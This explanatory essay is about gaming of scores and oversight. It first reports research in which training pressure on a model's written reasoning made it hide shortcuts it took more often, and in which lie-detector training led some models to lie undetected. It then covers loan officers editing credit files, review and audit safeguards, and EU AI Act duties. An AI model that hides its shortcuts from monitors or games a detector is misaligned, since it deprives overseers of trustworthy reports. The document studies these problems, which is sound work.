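Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers read this reasoning for signs that a model is taking a shortcut, such as satisfying a test without doing the task. Removing a mention of a shortcut does not stop the model from taking it, because the mention is an effect feature, like a visitor's cough.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results.

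| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Traits associated with shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggest that it was taking more shortcuts than before, but an overseer who read only its reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer than half as many.

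Counting words also exaggerates how much less open the model became. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the traits in the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89. By the end there would be 126, and it would mention 80 of them, so the number it disclosed would have fallen by about 10%, far less than 61%. The reasoning was still useful for finding individual shortcuts, since the model mentioned almost two thirds of them, but it had become a very poor guide to how common they were.

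In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The increase in shortcuts may have had another cause, because training against an imperfect grader can encourage shortcuts whether or not the reasoning is visible.

This kind of pressure can backfire even when developers only want fewer shortcuts. If they penalize a model when its reasoning shows signs of a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

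### When training with a lie detector produces honesty

Training against a monitor does not always go this way. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, examined when it makes a model honest and when it only improves the model's score. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a false one. An answer counted as false only if it contradicted the background facts.

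Researchers trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activity, using true labels for 5% of the examples, and then used it to help label the rest for training. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. They gave missed lies the highest score because they assumed that reviewers would prefer a lie they did not notice to the truth.

If the detector catches a share q of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth on average

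2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

This is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if q is below one third. A model that could not tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore be honest even with a fairly poor detector, but the results did not match this prediction.

| How the model learned | Share of lies the detector caught before training | False answers after training |
|---|---|---|
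| By trying out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| By trying out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From a fixed set of answers | 82% | 15% |

At a detection rate of 57%, a random lie is worth only about 0.3 points, yet the trained model lied almost all the time. Training had increased the share of lies that the detector missed, so the detection rate from before training no longer applied.

The detector's accuracy mattered most for models that learned by trying out their own answers. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of these models' answers were false. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers gave false ones less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They saw only one pair of answers to each question, so they had less opportunity to learn which lies were rewarded.

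A third condition was how far training could move the model from its starting point. When the model tried out its own answers, training maximised

R(x, y) − β D(π, π₀)

R is the reward for answer y to question x, and D measures how far the trained model π has moved from a reference model π₀. A larger β penalises that movement more heavily. The expression has the same form as the best response in strategic classification, a reward minus a term that grows with the size of the change. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of false answers fell towards zero as β increased, but with one that caught about 90%, β had much less effect. The method also needs an honest reference model, because a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference even if the reference is dishonest.

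In all of these runs, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth. Some models stayed honest anyway, because training had few undetected lies to learn from or because the models could not easily move towards them. In terms of the condition for operators, these safeguards made gaming harder but left its reward unchanged.

Cundy and Gleave used small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had already trained them to be honest. They tested one data set and simulated the reviewers with a formula, so the exact detection rate at which training starts to produce lies will probably differ in other settings.

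### Does greater capability make the problem worse?

One argument for this is that a more capable system has more ways to satisfy a measure. According to Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, a scoring rule can encourage the right kind of effort only if no easier combination of other efforts produces equally good features. The more a system can do, the more likely such a combination is to exist. Capable systems also take on work that is harder to check. A reader can judge an essay in a few minutes, but may need months to find out whether a research plan was good.

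However, capability also makes honest work easier. Under the condition derived earlier for operators, gaming is the better choice only if the effort it saves exceeds the combined value of the expected penalty and the stake. Suppose that value is 0.7. In the machine example, tampering takes 2 units of effort and maintenance takes 3, so tampering saves 1 unit and the operator tampers. If a more capable operator can do both jobs with half the effort, tampering saves only 0.5, and maintenance becomes the better choice. Capability therefore makes gaming less attractive if it reduces the effort of both in proportion and checking stays equally good. It makes gaming more attractive if it reduces the effort of gaming much faster than the effort of real work, or if it lowers the chance of discovery. The same comparison applies to how easily a training process can find each kind of answer, although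 the process does not weigh effort as a person does.

The experiments do not show which effect is larger. In the essay study by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less than GPT-3.5's, and the human scores for its essays were still rising in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues conclude that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but they compared only two models on one task. Zhao and colleagues have since reported high rates of false progress in code, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared, though code and essays are too different to show a trend.

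Cundy and Gleave found no clear relation between honesty and size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. But at the same detection rate, models generally lied more when they were trained with a more exact reward model, which stood in for a more powerful one. This result supports the concern about capability. However, the lie detectors were more accurate on larger models. Cundy and Gleave also expect larger models to learn from fewer missed lies, and they leave open which of these effects would be stronger at the scale of the leading systems.

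The usual reply to this concern is that developers do not rely on one score. They can keep separate tests out of training, and they see how people use the system after its release. The studies offer some support for this, since the researchers discovered the gaming with a second measure, such as human grades or more realistic tests. Developers also have more at stake than the bank's loan officers, who handed each loan to another department. A company whose coding assistant writes programs that crash will hear about it from customers and may lose them.

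Separate tests and customer feedback are a strong check when failures are visible, but both can become targets. Using a separate test to choose between versions inflates the chosen version's result on that test, just as it would on a public ranking. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real people asking new questions, but developers could still select versions that win those votes.

Users also cannot report failures they don't notice. In one example from Cundy and Gleave, a company's chief financial officer asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app. The system's log records that the app recommended age-inappropriate content to children. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the false one says everything has been normal and that app use is up 12%. An executive who has not read the log might well rate the false answer higher, and a developer who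 trained the next version on such ratings would reward it for lying.

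## What reduces gaming by overseers, and what does it cost?

As derived earlier, an operator prefers gaming when the cost of gaming plus the expected penalty is less than the cost of a real improvement minus the operator's stake in the outcome. Some safeguards change one of these amounts, while others limit what the operator knows or give someone else the final decision.

| Measure | What it changes | Best evidence | Main cost |
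|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model secret | How long operators take to find an edit that works | Mixed: seeing the rule seemed to help people in Kenya game it, but loan officers managed without | Less learning, and decisions that are harder to contest |
| Giving gameable features less weight | How large an edit has to be | Theory and one field experiment | Accuracy |
| Recommending only changes to causes | What the explanation points at | Simulations | Causal knowledge and harder actions |
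| Separate explanations for auditors and operators | Who learns how to reverse a decision | Argument only | Operators notice fewer faults |
| Recording and verifying edits | The chance of discovery | Records from one bank | Staff time |
| A second reviewer who isn't paid for approvals | Who makes the final decision | A natural experiment at one bank | Some good cases rejected |
| Auditing outcomes | The chance of discovery, months or years later | Default records from one bank | Large samples and long waits |

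### Keeping the model secret

Secrecy gives little protection against operators who can experiment. The loan officers Berg and colleagues studied received no explanations and found the edits they needed through repeated trials. A bank could cap the number of trials, but this would also block honest corrections. A milder rule would require officers to give a reason and attach a supporting document whenever they change an entry after seeing a score.

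Secrecy does the most harm to people who can't experiment. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections for low-skill service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. The case depended on the counterfactual claim that Behm would have got an interview with better test results. If employers keep their models secret, applicants can't find out whether such a claim is true.

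Disclosing one or two counterfactuals may not be enough either. A model might reject a Black woman who would still have failed as a white woman or a Black man, but would have passed as a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of protected characteristics, and with five characteristics there are at least 31. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose themselves. For operators, the limit would have to be per person, not per file, because someone with hundreds of files could otherwise run a few queries on each.

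Secrecy also causes problems inside the organization. Allegheny County wouldn't explain its tool to its call screeners, who kept probing it and ended up trusting it less.

### Changing the model

Dropping the sensor from the machine model would double its average squared error, but giving it less weight costs much less. Let b be the weight on the sensor and 1 − b the weight on maintenance. The average squared error is then

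(1 − b)² + b²

The original model gives the sensor reading a weight of b = 0.5 and has an error of 0.5. To pass the neglected machine by tampering, an operator has to raise the reading by 1/b units, at a cost of 1 per unit. One unit of maintenance is enough at any weight, because it raises both the log and the reading. If that unit costs 3, maintenance costs less than tampering when b is below one third. At b = 0.3, tampering costs about 3.3 and the error is 0.58, only 16% higher than before.

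However, the new model relies more on the maintenance log. If falsifying the log costs 0.1 per unit, an operator's cost of passing the machine falls from 0.2 under the old weights to about 0.14. Reducing the weight on one gameable feature helps only if the features that gain weight are harder to fake.

A designer also has to know how hard each feature is to fake, which took the researchers in Kenya months to measure.

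### Changing the advice

The main drawback of better advice is that it requires causal knowledge, which a plain explanation does not, as *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out. Avasarala and colleagues report that causal recourse substantially reduces the incentive to game when developers design the model and the advice together, though their credit test relied on an assumed causal graph.

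Operators might care that improvement-focused advice carries over better to other models. König and colleagues tested whether other models, trained on the same data to similar accuracy, would accept people who had followed advice based on the original model. These models usually rejected people who had followed plain counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but accepted almost as many of those who had followed improvement-focused advice as the original model did.

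This suggests that a lender could easily check for gaming by running every file that passes on resubmission through a second model of similar accuracy and looking more closely at those that fail. Failure would not prove gaming, because an honest change that only just reaches one model's threshold may fall short of another's.

Showing several routes to acceptance is easier, since it takes no causal knowledge. In the experiment with career counselors, people given two counterfactuals often chose the one that suited the student's timetable. But an operator learns more about where the decision boundary lies from each extra route, so this measure suits applicants better than operators who routinely edit files.

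### Should auditors and operators get different explanations?

König and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper that an explanation used to contest a decision must accurately reflect the model, while advice on getting a better decision must accurately reflect the world. They add that the two uses can overlap, since a successful challenge also gets the decision reversed.

Huang and Grote make a similar distinction between contesting a decision and seeking recourse. Someone who contests a past decision wants it changed and suspects an error that the institution may prefer to hide. Someone seeking recourse accepts the past decision as legitimate and wants to change a future one. In their hypothetical example, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. He can use the fact about experience to plan and the fact about race to complain. They conclude that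 one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes, because people can seldom change the features that matter for a complaint, such as race or age.

By the same reasoning, auditors and operators may need different explanations. An auditor, like someone contesting a decision, wants to find every change that reverses the verdict, especially changes that shouldn't reverse it. An operator handling a live case is more like someone seeking a better decision. In the factory, the auditor would learn that changing a sensor reading alone can make a machine pass, while the operator would learn that this machine needs maintenance.

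For mortgages, it works fairly well to tell a loan originator to check for unrecorded income and debts without saying that another $460 of income may be enough. The originator could still correct errors in the file but wouldn't know how much income to invent. Mentioning debts would also make the search less one-sided. The main drawback is that an honest originator couldn't tell whether a file was $460 or $4,000 short, and so whether the search was worth the time.

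Giving explanations only to auditors works badly in Allegheny County, where the call screeners could notice wrong scores that an auditor reading the file months later might miss. The screeners also had little opportunity or reason to change the inputs, so withholding explanations from them would weaken oversight without preventing much gaming. Restricting explanations to auditors therefore makes most sense where operators can edit inputs freely and gain from approvals.

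Even there, the separation fails if operators can resubmit files without limit, because they can then work out the auditor's explanation themselves. The separation also requires an auditor who cannot edit live files and who chooses which counterfactuals to test, since the model's owner could leave out any that reflect badly on the model.

Withholding counterfactual explanations may hinder operators less than it seems. Huang and Grote argue that these explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If someone has typed a debt of €9,000 as €90,000, an operator can find the mistake by comparing the entry with the bank statement, without knowing what would reverse the decision.

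### Recording and verifying edits

A lender that keeps only the final version of a file can't tell whether anyone changed it. Berg and colleagues could link repeated trials to defaults only because one of the bank's systems had stored every trial. Storage is cheap, but the record may reveal less if officers know about it, because they could experiment on an invented application first and then enter the real one once.

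Checks should cover the entries that operators can change without a supporting document. At that bank, these were mainly debts and costs, so collecting more salary certificates would have missed most of the problem. Comparing the stated debts with an outside source, such as a credit bureau, would have been more useful.

The bank could feasibly have checked every edit that turned a rejection into an acceptance. About 5,600 applications first failed and later passed during the two years of the study, which is fewer than six per branch across more than 1,000 branches. The checks would also have delayed honest applicants, but only those whose files an officer had changed.

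Another option is to assign data entry to someone whose pay does not depend on approvals. This removes the motive to falsify an entry but requires extra staff. Some knowledge about the customer would also be lost, because the person who meets them knows the most about them.

### A second reviewer with different incentives

The best evidence on this measure comes from *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), which studied 76,372 mortgage applications made to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers, who were paid by volume, entered the details of each application. The bank's system then computed a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager, who received a fixed salary, worked in a central office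 and never spoke to the applicant.

Reviewed and unreviewed loans differ in many ways, so comparing their overall default rates would be misleading. Berg used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and below a threshold. Applications with slightly different ratings should carry similar risks, so a sudden change in defaults at the threshold is probably due to the review. The bank also moved the threshold in May 2009, after which loans for 90% to 100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval if the rating was 6 or worse. The table gives the share of these loans that defaulted within two years.

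| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% (officer alone) | 4.4% (officer alone) |
| 6 | 14.2% (officer alone) | 2.5% (with risk manager) |
| 7 | 17.4% (officer alone) | 3.5% (with risk manager) |
| 8 | 16.0% (officer alone) | 4.8% (with risk manager) |

Before the change, loans rated 6 defaulted more often than loans rated 5, as expected if the rating tracks risk. Afterwards, they defaulted less often. Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default at the threshold by 66%. A separate comparison of loans affected and unaffected by the new rule gives a reduction of almost 60%.

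This is strong evidence that a second reviewer improved outcomes, but weaker evidence that the reviewer reduced gaming. Officers could edit a file to avoid review by the risk managers. Such files would make the loans that officers approved alone look worse, which would exaggerate the benefit of review. To correct for this, Berg sorted applications by the officer's first entries. The estimated reduction in defaults fell slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, which is consistent with some officers editing files to avoid review. A bank can make review harder to avoid by using the first entries, or a random draw, to decide which files a second person sees.

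Some of the benefit came from checking inputs. One officer had entered the rent from an applicant's other apartment twice, and the risk manager rejected the loan after correcting the figure. In other cases, the reviewer used information that the score left out. For example, a risk manager approved a €500,000 mortgage for a couple on fixed-term contracts after asking for their CVs, which showed excellent degrees and internships.

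In slides for a talk on the study, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church's process for declaring saints, who knows no more than the others but has different incentives. The data indirectly support this view, since review helped as much with experienced officers as with inexperienced ones. But Berg compared officers with each other and had no measure of the risk managers' skill, so expertise could still explain part of the effect.

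The burden of review falls mostly on applicants. Only 28% of the applications that needed review became loans, compared with 43% of the others, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Suppose 5% of loans like these would default within two years without review, and review halves that rate by turning some applicants away. If it rejects a third of them, 10% of those rejected would have defaulted. If it rejects a fifth, which is close to the risk managers' actual rejection rate, 15% would have. Either way, at least 85% of the rejected borrowers would not have defaulted in that time. The bank still gains by rejecting them, because it expected to lose about 30% of the loan in each default. That comes to roughly 1.5% to 2.3% a year on these borrowers, which is more than its margin of about 1%.

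A reviewer may also provoke the behavior that the review is meant to prevent. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people put in less effort when they felt controlled, and a study by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to internal controls by inflating their subjective assessments of borrowers.

### A worked outcome audit

An outcome audit checks whether edited cases turn out as well as unedited cases with the same final score. Suppose a lender samples loans that only just passed.

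| | Unedited | Edited after a first score |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Defaults within 12 months | 72 | 108 |
| Default rate | 6% | 9% |

The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 5.1, so the edits have probably made the score less accurate. The share of edits that were gaming is much less certain. If the edited applicants would have defaulted 12% of the time at their original scores, the formula given earlier puts that share at one half, but the confidence interval runs from 15% to 85%. To measure that default rate, the lender would have to lend to some applicants who had failed.

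The number of loans needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p_u(1 − p_u) + p_e(1 − p_e)] / (p_e − p_u)²

where p_u and p_e are the true default rates of unedited and edited loans. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

| Default rate, unedited | Default rate, edited | Loans needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 6% | 9% | 1,200 |
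| 6% | 7% | 9,500 |

Edited loans are usually scarcer than unedited ones. Even with unlimited unedited loans for comparison, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 700 edited ones. This kind of audit can assess a bank or a large region but not an individual officer, because the average officer in the consumer loan study handled about 43 applications in two years, most of which would not have been edited and approved.

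The lender should compare loans by exact score rather than rounded rating, because files that officers edited until they passed tend to fall at the bottom of their rating band.

### When the outcome is slow or hidden

If the outcome takes years to appear, an auditor needs a substitute that the operator can't edit. A lender might use missed payments in the first few months. A factory might take apart a random sample of machines. A child welfare agency might use hospital admissions for injury, as Grimon and Mills did, or ask an experienced worker to reassess the original evidence without seeing the score.

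Checking the entries themselves is often the quickest substitute for an outcome audit, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for anyone to default. Suppose 5% of unedited files and 25% of edited ones contain a false entry. An auditor could detect this difference by comparing about 60 files from each group with payroll and credit bureau records. But this check misses edits that are true but came from a one-sided search, so a lender could run it every month and still run the outcome audit once a year.

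### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates "deployers", the organizations that use an AI system, when the system counts as high-risk, as credit scoring systems usually do. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 26(4), deployers who control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

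These duties only partly address gaming. A competent, well-trained loan officer can still earn a bonus for every approval. Article 26(4) does not mention accuracy, so it is unclear whether it covers a single understated debt. Keeping logs for six months is also too short for an audit based on defaults within a year, although banks keep their logs under separate financial rules.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says one reason is that technical standards arrived late. Systems on the market before the applicable date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

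Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this includes decisions in which a human took part. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still August 2, 2026, and Article 86 took effect then because the amendment did not postpone it. Its practical reach is uncertain for now, because the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system.

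In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific main reasons. A lender can comply with a short list of reasons and doesn't have to say what change would have reversed the decision. The statement goes to the applicant, and the requirement doesn't limit what the lender shows its own loan officers.
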